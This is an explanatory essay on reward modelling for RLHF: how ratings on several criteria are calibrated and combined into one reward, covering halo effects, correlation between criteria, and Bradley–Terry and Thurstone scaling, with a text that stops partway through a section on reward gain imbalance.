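# Combining human ratings of several interacting quality criteria into one reward

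## Criteria, overall judgements and the intended objective

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system in training, called the policy, produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. In a game, the final score can serve as the reward, but an explanation, a translation or a cleaned-up voice recording has no such score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define formally, and that the substitutes designers write down often reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value of its own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses human judgements to define the objective.

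People can give those judgements in two forms. An overall judgement is a rating of a whole output or a choice between two. A criterion is one quality, such as accuracy, clarity or background noise, and a criterion score is the number that a rater, a test or a model gives an output on that quality alone. Before criterion scores can be used for training, they need a combination rule, which is a function that turns several scores into one reward.

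Overall judgements avoid that step, and they are easy to give. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway raters, often without being mentioned in their instructions. If the longer answer is also more accurate, a rater who likes length and a rater who likes accuracy will record the same choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the choice as depending on a list of qualities and a list of weights, both of which change with the question and the pair of answers. Separate criterion scores show the qualities, but somebody still has to supply the weights.

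Separate criteria also allow the most suitable judge to assess each quality. A test suite can check code, a speech recogniser can count misheard words, and a person can judge tone. This works only if the criteria are specific. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) advises against entries like "overall high-quality response" unless the writer breaks them into properties that a judge can check one by one. It also advises dropping duplicates, since "the answer is accurate" adds little beside "the dates, people, and locations are accurate".

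### From judgements to a reward

Training needs far more scores than people can give by hand. Developers therefore build a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score new outputs. In the common design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number. Its training data are mostly pairwise choices, and the Bradley–Terry model connects choices to numbers. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a judge prefers *i* is

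$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, and the scale has no natural zero.

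A one-unit gap may also not be worth the same on different criteria. Suppose a team fits one such model to "which answer is clearer?" and another to "which answer is more accurate?". On either scale, a gap of 1 means that about 73 judges in 100 pick the higher-scoring output, but neither scale measures how much accuracy a given gain in clarity is worth.

A rubric is a more explicit instrument: a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge checks an output. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts. Five entries are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and five are looser principles (clear organisation, no irrelevant detail). Another format in the same book gives positive items a weight from 1 to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. The usual way to turn such a list into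 one number is a weighted sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) writes it as

$$S_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's score on criterion *i* and $w_i$ its weight. Take an answer that fully meets an item of weight 5, half meets an item of weight 3, and commits a mistake of weight −2. Its reward is (5 + 1.5 − 2)/8, or about 0.56. The formula treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. It also allows compensation, which means making up for a failure on one criterion with gains on others: five style points of weight 1 buy back one factual item of weight 5.

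The last link is the algorithm that uses the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and compares it with its siblings. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of output *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

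Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 if one ignores $\epsilon$. So if all four answers to a prompt are equally accurate but differ slightly in clarity, clarity has its full effect on that update, even with a weight of 0.1. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes a way around a version of this problem. The developers combine intelligibility and voice similarity with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, rescale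 the result, add a rescaled score for prosody (rhythm and intonation), and only then compute the advantage. They warn that computing a separate advantage for each part could give too much influence to a score that hardly varies.

### Correlation and interaction

Correlation and interaction between criteria can each complicate a weighted sum, and the literature sometimes uses one word for both. Two criteria are correlated in a given set of outputs when their scores tend to rise and fall together. They interact when the value people place on improving one depends on the level of the other.

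The table below lists four invented outputs, each scored 0 or 1 for accuracy and for clarity. Two columns show how often each output appears in two batches, and the last two show its value to two readers.

| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Share of balanced batch | Share of skewed batch | Worth if clarity always adds 1 | Worth if clarity makes errors worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 25% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
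| Q | 0 | 1 | 25% | 5% | 1 | −1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 25% | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 25% | 45% | 3 | 3 |

The correlation between accuracy and clarity is 0 in the balanced batch and 0.8 in the skewed batch. Either reader can judge either batch. For the reader to whom clarity always adds 1, worth is twice the accuracy plus the clarity in both batches, so the criteria don't interact even when they are correlated. The other reader thinks a fluent mistake misleads more people than a muddled one, so for this reader the criteria interact even in the balanced batch, where they are uncorrelated. No fixed weights reproduce this reader's ranking, because ranking S above R requires a positive weight on clarity and ranking P above Q requires a negative one.

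However, correlation can hide interaction. Suppose someone uses the simple sum to predict the preferences of the reader who dislikes fluent mistakes, and checks it on random pairs of different outputs. The sum picks the wrong winner in one out of six pairs from the balanced batch, but in only about one out of thirteen from the skewed batch. The reader's values are the same in both cases, and the error rate is lower in the skewed batch because clear but wrong answers are rare there.

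Labreuche's presentation on multi-criteria decision analysis, *On the interest of interacting criteria in MCDA*, gives an example of students marked out of 20. Among students with 16 in mathematics, one with 11 in statistics and 9 in languages ranks above one with 13 in statistics and 7 in languages. Among students with 6 in mathematics, the order is reversed. Both comparisons trade two points of statistics for two of languages, so no fixed weights can reproduce both rankings. Labreuche also uses the term interaction for statistical dependence (pupils good at mathematics tend to be good at physics). The narrower sense, in which the preferred trade-off between criteria depends on another criterion, is the useful one here because it calls for a different remedy from statistical dependence.

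The correlation between criteria can also change while everyone's values stay the same. *CorrGRPO* (2026) tracks two rewards during the training of a coding model, one for programs that run without errors and one for programs that pass all their tests. After the share of programs that run had levelled off, the pass rate kept rising, from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the correlation between the rewards also rose overall. A program has to run to pass its tests, so as the pass rate rises, more programs earn both rewards. A correlation that a team measures before training therefore describes only the model's outputs at that time.

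### What the intended objective can mean

The intended objective is the ranking of outputs, and of trade-offs between them, that the combined reward is supposed to reproduce. Authors use the idea in at least three ways, and each requires a different test of whether the combination recovers the objective.

The intended objective can mean the designer's stated weights. To test the reward, we then apply the declared rule to the criterion scores and check whether the reward gives the same order. If the declared rule is incomplete, it may not produce an order. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to get to campus. One answer names two travel options and mentions cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. If the first two of these criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the first answer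 wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Pan and colleagues would accept a winner only if every weighting that the rubric permits favours the same answer.

AI judges do not reliably withhold an overall verdict when criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results for each criterion and told them to declare no winner when each answer was better on at least one. With reasoning modes off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In a separate test, turning reasoning on nearly eliminated these violations (2 in 9,720 judgements). But better rule-following cannot settle how to trade off criteria when no rule specifies it. When the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol judged response texts without specified trade-offs, it chose a winner in 176 of 400 conflict presentations and stated no premise for the choice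 in 119 of those.

The intended objective can also mean raters' overall judgements, in which case the combined reward can be tested statistically against them. *FACES* (2026), on emotional-support conversation, compares each criterion's reward with human scores for that criterion, then the combined reward with human ratings of overall quality. The second comparison gives a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. In *CogEvol* (2026), people gave 128 generated learning pages overall ratings without seeing the rewards. The reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25 on the same 0-to-1 scale. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so overrating every page by the same amount would do no harm, but ranking pages in the wrong order would.

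High agreement with overall judgements is not always evidence for the chosen weights, however. HUMAINE, a dataset that Pan and colleagues analyse, records human comparisons of AI answers on four criteria along with an overall winner. In 78% of its 30,425 evaluation comparisons, one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any positive weights pick that answer, so these comparisons cannot be used to tell good weights from bad. The answer matched the rater's strict overall choice more than 99% of the time. Pan and colleagues then limited each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40, which settled another 756 comparisons. Disagreement in this added group was still low, at 3.9%, but these were conflicts with three criteria against one, and the evenly split conflicts stayed undecided.

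It also matters whose judgement is the target. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues predicted each rater's verdict from that rater's own criterion scores and were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of the other three raters, the error rate was 28.8%. An adequate combination rule can therefore miss the target because the scores came from other people.

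Finally, the objective can be a later outcome, such as whether the user completed the task. The reward can then be tested by checking whether outputs with higher rewards lead to more success. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) examines two studies of people working with AI and finds that participants' ratings overlap heavily. In one study, people who rated the outcome highly also tended to rate the agent and its communication highly. The paper therefore uses separately scored task performance as its measure of quality and keeps the ratings for comparison. The performance score also comes from a rubric, so some of the problem of combining criteria remains. Few tasks have a cleaner outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

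A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a tutoring system's reward might give accuracy twice the weight of clarity, as its designer declared, while hurried raters prefer clearer answers to more accurate ones, and pupils learn equally well from either.

### The usual procedure

*FlowCred* (2026), on models that generate video from text, shows a common way to combine several criteria into one reward. The reward is a weighted sum of four automatic scores, with weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. Before adding the scores, the developers standardize each one and cut it off at 3 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. They measured each score's mean and standard deviation once, on 2,048 videos set aside for this purpose, and then kept both fixed. A blinded study of human preferences provides an outside check.

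The first step is a form of per-criterion calibration, which sets the scale of each criterion using tests that vary or judge that criterion alone. Here the unit for each criterion is the spread of one pool of videos on that criterion. If the pool had varied more on some criterion, the same visible improvement would have earned less reward, even with the same weights. Other methods base the unit on differences that people can perceive. The human study at the end is a joint test, in which several criteria vary together and people judge the whole.

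A team may calibrate each criterion separately, choose weights and run a limited number of joint tests, yet still get a combined reward that does not match the objective people intended. Separate calibration alone cannot rule this out, because varying one criterion while holding the others fixed does not show whether the result would differ if the others were fixed at different levels. Decision theory gives exact independence conditions under which this gap is harmless. Training adds another difficulty, because a policy optimized strongly enough against the reward can end up producing outputs unlike any that people judged.

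The joint tests have to cover what the separate tests miss, and there are always few of them. Ten pass-or-fail criteria, as many as the museum rubric has, allow 1,024 profiles and 45 pairs of criteria that might interact. Lambert says a single human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, and a rubric of that kind often applies to only one prompt among thousands. Human judges will never see most profiles, and the result depends heavily on which ones they do see.

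## Why ratings of different criteria move together

Two datasets that NVIDIA released for training reward models show how closely scores on different criteria can track each other. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people scored 37,120 answers from a single language model on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has scores for 21,362 answers from several models and a few human writers, with at least three raters per answer. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, which the HelpSteer2 guidelines describe as an overall quality rating.

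| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and coherence must also move together. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their 0.8525 correlation), and the four attributes together account for 73.0%. Coherence therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses correctness. Since coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, this is possible only if coherence and correctness correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A correlation that high could have several quite different causes.

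### Definitions and scoring rules

Some of the correlation comes from how the criteria are worded. The HelpSteer guidelines define correctness as making no mistakes and also covering everything the prompt asks for. Coherence includes not repeating oneself, and verbosity is about extra wording, so a repeated paragraph lowers coherence and raises verbosity by definition. One example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light. An answer that copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence but only 1 for correctness, because it is faithful to the passage but leaves out most of the content. If a team read "correctness" as truthfulness and added a separate completeness criterion, it would penalise that omission twice, since the correctness rating already covers completeness.

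A team can check for such overlap before collecting any ratings by taking each defect, such as a missing fact or a self-contradiction, and counting how many scores the written rules lower for it. HelpSteer2 also has raters tick boxes such as "key information is missing" and "contains repetitions", so an analyst can see which defect led to a low score.

A scoring rule can also make two criteria correlate by setting the score for one to zero when an answer fails the other. Both HelpSteer guidelines give a completely irrelevant answer 0 for correctness, even if everything in it is true. Suppose 80% of answers are relevant, half of all answers are factually correct, and the two are independent. With the rule applied, the recorded pass-or-fail scores correlate at 0.41. Raters can record correctness with and without the rule to measure how much it contributes. Gated rewards create the same kind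 of correlation during training.

### The outputs and how they reached the raters

Other correlations are real features of the outputs. A stronger model tends to be both more accurate and clearer. Suppose one model averages two points higher than another on both criteria, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on each criterion. Even if the two criteria are uncorrelated within each model's outputs, pooling equal numbers of outputs from the two models gives a correlation of 0.5.

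HelpSteer used one model, so differences between models can't explain the correlations between its ratings. Differences between prompts can still contribute to them, because a hard prompt can make the same model both less accurate and less clear. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this effect. For GRPO, the correlation within a prompt matters more than the correlation pooled across prompts.

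The choice of which outputs to rate can hide a relationship between criteria or create one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that in *SummEval*, a collection of human-rated summaries, 89% of the human scores for consistency and 88% of those for fluency are the top mark. Scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with most other scores. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang and colleagues similarly attribute to most HelpSteer2 answers being coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

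Their standard deviations support this reading. Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by that of coherence gives a slope, the average difference in helpfulness that goes with one extra point of coherence. The slope rose from 0.81 in HelpSteer to 0.97 in HelpSteer2, even though the correlation fell. Anyone comparing correlations between two batches should also compare the slopes and spreads.

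Filtering outputs can make uncorrelated criteria correlate. In the balanced batch of four invented outputs described earlier, accuracy and clarity were uncorrelated. If a developer removes P, the output that fails on both, and shows raters equal numbers of Q, R and S, the correlation becomes −0.5. HelpSteer2 excluded about 10% of its samples because raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another probably provoke more disagreement, so this filter may have raised the published correlations. Developers can check for this effect by measuring the correlations in an unfiltered random sample from the current policy.

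### Halo and surface features

The halo effect is the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence the scores for separate qualities. Thorndike (1920) examined ratings by army officers and judged the correlations between qualities "too high and too even". For three of the raters, ratings of physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Bingham and Freyd's textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats Thorndike's figures for another case, in which one judge rated 137 aviation cadets. Those ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character.

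Calling the correlations "too high" requires a guess about the true correlation, and fit men may really make better leaders. Their being "too even" is more useful evidence. If physique is about as closely tied to character as to intelligence, one general impression could plausibly produce both correlations. This is still only a clue, since a common cause of the traits themselves could produce equally even correlations.

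Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a better test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 model outputs and asked other crowdworkers to rate overall quality. As a check, they paired some answers with one that the same model wrote for a different prompt. The stray answer should be about as factual as its partner, and they had instructed raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked the stray answers down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves, though not for repetition. Whether such ratings show a halo effect can depend on the instructions, because under the HelpSteer rule on irrelevant answers, a low correctness score for a stray answer would have been right.

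Language models used as judges show a similar pattern. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then correlated the residuals. These correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at several things, and Sunkavalli does not treat them as evidence of halo.

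It is unclear whether model judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison suggested somewhat more in the models, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones. A later check on two sets of the same English essays reversed the result. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Human raters on these sets had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calibration included only humans, so halo figures from studies with different set-ups are not comparable. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), on feedback to students, reports that several qualities correlated in 200 human-rated items, while most correlations were near zero in 2,000 items rated by a language model. That might mean the model showed less halo, but noisier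 scoring or a different mix of feedback would also lower the correlations.

A specific surface feature can also mislead raters on several criteria at once, even if they form no general impression. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make answers more or less assertive. Because the tone might have changed the true error rate, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors and misreadings of the prompt overall, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also wrongly saw assertive answers as less repetitive. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, but Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes which.

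Asking raters for their reasons is a poor way to detect whether a confident tone affects their correctness ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written justifications mention style and 1.4% mention factors related to flattery. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% contain words linked to correctness and 49.5% contain words linked to coherence. But a rater who overlooks an error because the answer sounds confident has no reason to mention its tone. A more direct test is to compare ratings with checked facts, separately for assertive and cautious answers.

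Length is harder to classify because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a policy on length alone. The score from a separate, stronger reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. That reward model stood in for human judgement, so the experiment can't show at what length people's ratings would have started to fall, but it suggests that quality rises with length only up to a point.

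### Why the source decides the remedy

A part shared by all the criterion scores can account for most of the variance in a combined reward, even when the scores are only weakly correlated. For example, each of ten scores might be the sum of a separate part with variance 1 and a shared part with variance 0.25. If all these parts are independent, any two scores have a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. When the ten scores are added, the separate parts contribute a variance of 10. The shared part is counted ten times, so it contributes 10² × 0.25 = 25, or 71% of the total variance.

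If the shared part is halo, most of the variation in the reward is measurement error, and a policy may gain more by making a good general impression than by improving on any one criterion. In that case the team needs better measurement. If the shared part comes from a common cause, the same 71% is real quality, and a procedure that removes the correlation would discard it. If two criteria share a definition, the ratings may be accurate, but the quality they share receives both weights. The team can fix that by merging the criteria or dividing one weight between them, but not by collecting more ratings. The correlation table looks the same in all of these cases, so the team can't choose a remedy from that table alone.

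Averaging over many raters reduces halo effects that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove surface biases that most people share, such as trust in an assertive tone. Checking factual claims against sources works better than adding raters. If the criteria correlate because of how the outputs were selected, the team should draw a new sample before changing its scores or weights. Strong correlations, whatever their cause, also make regression weights unstable.

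Halo casts some doubt on evidence that appears to support a combination rule. In most of the HUMAINE comparisons, one answer matched or beat the other on every criterion. Some of those answers may really have been better in every respect, but a rater who liked one answer overall could have produced the same scores. In MultiPref, raters' own criterion scores predicted their verdicts better than other raters' scores did. Halo could help explain this too, though real disagreement about the answers would have the same effect.

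### Designs that tell the sources apart

One option is to have different people score different criteria. Suppose rater $r$ gives output $i$ a score on criterion $a$ of

$$x^{r}_{ia} = q_{ia} + h^{r}_{i} + e^{r}_{ia}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the output on that criterion, $h$ is the rater's general impression beyond what the quality explains, and $e$ is independent noise. If $h$ is independent of quality and differs independently between raters, then

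$$\text{same rater: } \mathrm{Cov}(q_a,q_b)+\mathrm{Var}(h) \qquad \text{different raters: } \mathrm{Cov}(q_a,q_b)$$

So if accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.60 when the same people score both and at 0.35 when different people do, private impressions account for the 0.25 difference. The remaining 0.35 may still reflect both a common cause and overlapping definitions. It also includes any bias the raters share, which would violate the assumption that $h$ is independent across raters.

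*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) allows a rough version of this comparison, because people and language models both rated tutoring conversations on four qualities. Scores for different qualities correlated strongly within each group of raters, but human scores correlated only weakly with model scores. If the conversations had caused most of the correlation, human scores for one quality should have tracked model scores for another. However, people and models also agreed poorly when they rated the same quality, so at least one group may have been measuring something else. The paper does not establish whether the qualities overlap by definition, in the raters' perception, or both.

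With model judges, a cheaper version is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this on six inexpensive judges in an exploratory analysis added after registration. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time in its main runs for the same reason. But every call still gives the same text to the same model, so the same impression can affect each rating.

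Edits that change only one quality give more direct evidence about cause. A tester might replace a correct date with a wrong one, change nothing else, and ask for a clarity score. If the score drops, a common cause in the outputs can't explain it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the idea to language models that evaluate business models. Adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed an option shifted ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points relative to a control with an unknown backer. A human analyst might reasonably count such backing as evidence, so it is debatable how much of the shift is error.

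It is also hard to edit an output so that only one criterion changes. Hosking and colleagues' instructions to answer cautiously raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the main comparison. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter. Even a perfect edit shows only that raters respond to a change, not how much of the correlation in ordinary outputs comes from that response. And a drop in clarity ratings after a factual edit could reflect overlapping definitions as easily as a halo effect.

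Randomising the order of questions is the easiest of these designs to run. Half the raters score clarity before accuracy, and the other half score accuracy first. If accuracy scores depend on the order, the first rating is influencing the second. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the ratings are independent, because raters may form an impression while reading the output and bring it to both questions in either order. Hosking and colleagues suspect that first impressions of this kind affected their own raters, who saw the error criteria before the outputs.

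## Calibrating one criterion at a time

In a weighted sum, the unit of each criterion matters as much as its weight. If raters score clarity from 0 to 100 and accuracy from 0 to 5, and the weights are equal, the total depends almost entirely on clarity. Calibrating each criterion separately gives its scale a defined unit and sometimes a defined zero. Each weight then has a clear meaning as the reward for one more unit of its criterion. Someone still has to decide what that unit is worth, and the scores may be noisy.

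### Standardised ratings

The simplest unit is the standard deviation of the ratings. As with the FlowCred scores described earlier, a team subtracts the criterion's mean from each rating and divides by the standard deviation. It can do this separately for each rater, which makes ratings from someone who only uses 2 to 4 comparable with those from someone who uses 1 to 5. This assumes that both raters saw outputs of similar quality. If one of them happened to get better outputs, standardising removes a real difference.

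Rating scales for the same criterion also shift with the material. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, describe the LIVE dataset, in which observers rated image quality in seven sessions with one type of distortion in each. Isolating the distortions made the task easier but gave each session its own quality scale. To align these scales, the researchers ran eight further experiments in which observers re-rated a sample of images from all seven sessions, and used the new ratings to rescale the old ones.

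Standardising also can't recover distinctions missing from the ratings. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated hypotheses, all the systems' average rubric scores fall within one point of each other on a 1-to-5 scale, because the model judge gives near-top marks to anything without an obvious defect. Head-to-head comparisons spread the same systems over several hundred points. The wider range proves little on its own because the units aren't comparable, but the two methods also rank many of the systems differently. Stretching the rubric scores to a standard deviation of 1 would magnify the judge's errors along with the differences in quality.

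A judge that ranks outputs better on one criterion doesn't necessarily get the gaps between scores right. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two automated judges on 56 graded outcomes in a simulated shopping task. One had the higher rank correlation with the true reward (0.410 against 0.370) but also the larger average error (0.336 against 0.288), because it tended to give decisive scores such as 0.2 and 1.0. That judge is probably the better choice for ranking outputs on that criterion alone, but if a team adds its scores to those for other criteria, the exaggerated gaps will also affect the total.

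### Units from paired comparisons

With paired comparisons, people don't have to agree on what a 4 means. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk convert choices into scores with a model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each time an observer looks at image *i*, its perceived quality is a random draw from a normal distribution around a true value $q_i$. If the amount of randomness is the same for every image, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

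$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{1.4826}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 1.4826 sets the unit: a gap of 1 means that 75% of observers choose *i*, halfway between guessing and certainty. A gap of 2 means 91%.

Suppose 27 of 30 observers prefer image B to A, and 23 of 30 prefer C to B. Inverting the formula puts B 1.90 units above A and C 1.08 units above B. If all 30 also prefer C to A, the same inversion gives an infinite gap between them, which can't be right. If the true gap were 2.98 units, the sum of the other two, observers would choose C about 98% of the time, and a sample of 30 would be unanimous about half the time. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore fit all the scores together, finding the values that make the observers' choices most probable. They add a mild assumption that gaps are moderate, because unanimous answers otherwise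 push the scores too far apart. They also advise comparing images close enough in quality that observers will disagree.

The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, also converts score gaps into preference probabilities, but with a slightly different curve. A gap of about 1.10 corresponds to a 75% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. Dividing the scores by 1.10 makes a gap of 2 correspond to 90%, almost the same as in Thurstone's model.

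Thurstone scores, like Bradley–Terry scores, have no natural zero, so analysts usually set one item's score to 0. The choice of zero doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks answers, but it can change the ranking if the combination rule multiplies scores. If one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and another scores 2 and 2.5, the products are 4 and 5, so the second answer wins. Adding 5 to every score makes the products 54 and 52.5, so the first wins, although the evidence from the comparisons is the same.

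ISO's *Quality ruler method* (2012) gives photography researchers a scale tied to physical reference images, with zero fixed at minimal image information and one unit roughly equal to one just-noticeable difference (JND). A JND is the smallest change that people detect at a set rate, often 75%. It is still a standard unit for image quality, and ISO/IEC's *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity images* (2026) uses it to measure how closely a compressed image resembles its source.

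### Equal units and unequal worth

The unit depends on the question people answered. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the example of two copies of a photograph, one noisy and one blurred. Almost anyone can tell them apart, so they differ by many just-noticeable differences (JNDs), yet observers may find them equally bad. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore call the units just-objectionable differences when they come from asking which image is better. If a team asks "which is noisier?" and "which is more distorted?", it gets two scales of detectability, and neither measures how much the change matters.

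People can notice an improvement without finding it large enough to act on. *The just meaningful difference in speech-to-noise ratio* (McShefferty, Whitmer and Akeroyd, 2016) puts the just-noticeable improvement in the level of speech relative to noise at about 3 decibels. People needed an improvement of 6 to 8 decibels before they were willing, at least half the time, to swap devices or visit a clinic for it.

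Stronger noise reduction in hearing aids removes more noise but distorts the speech. In *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction*, Brons, Dreschler and colleagues measured the point at which each listener could detect the distortion. That threshold didn't correlate with the strength of noise reduction the listener preferred, and every participant preferred a setting above it, accepting audible distortion in exchange for less noise. A designer who knew a listener's just-noticeable difference (JND) for distortion would therefore still not have known how much noise reduction that listener wanted.

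The exchange rate also differs between people. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* divided 32 participants in one experiment into two equal groups, one sensitive to noise and the other to distortion. If two such groups compare strong and weak processing and each votes for the setting it prefers, each setting gets 50% of the votes, and Thurstone's model assigns them the same quality even if nobody in the sample is indifferent between them.

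A team could ask raters to judge overall quality even when it varies only one distortion at a time. The noise and blur scales would then at least both measure preference. But the team would still not know how bad an image with both distortions looks. Researchers have had to use images with combined distortions to test rules for adding the quality losses.

### Probabilities that an output meets a criterion

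Rubrics usually ask whether an output meets a criterion, so a probability is a natural score. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a language model the prompt, the response and one criterion, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

$$D=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No}), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

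A raw score $D$ of 0 gives a probability $p$ of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. This scale has a meaningful top and bottom that are the same for every criterion. But $p$ measures how confident the judge is, not how well the output does. A response with one small factual slip and a response with ten serious errors can both get a probability near 0 on "all facts are correct".

The probabilities also have to match how often outputs meet the criterion, and whether they do depends on how researchers extract them. Xie and colleagues tested the same 1.7-billion-parameter model in three ways. Its weighted accuracy was 0.518 when it wrote out its verdict and 0.766 when they compared "Yes" and "No" directly. It rose to 0.875 when they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

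The test uses PointRubric, a dataset built for it that has 1,042 questions with four responses each. Every question has six criteria, of which two are hard requirements with weight 3 and four are softer ones with weight 1. One response meets all six, one is deliberately poor, and the other two vary. The labels treated as true come from GPT-4o. A human annotator checked 600 of them and agreed with 90.9% after weighting. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

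### Reward gain imbalance

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses PointRubric to study what happens when a judge separates good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. The paper defines the gain of criterion *k*, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's mean score on outputs that meet the criterion minus its mean score on outputs that don't.

Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if output *i* really meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's score $D_{ik}$ then splits into a baseline $a_k$, the gain if the output meets the criterion, and a residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ for everything else:

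$$D_{ik}=a_k+\Delta_kY_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

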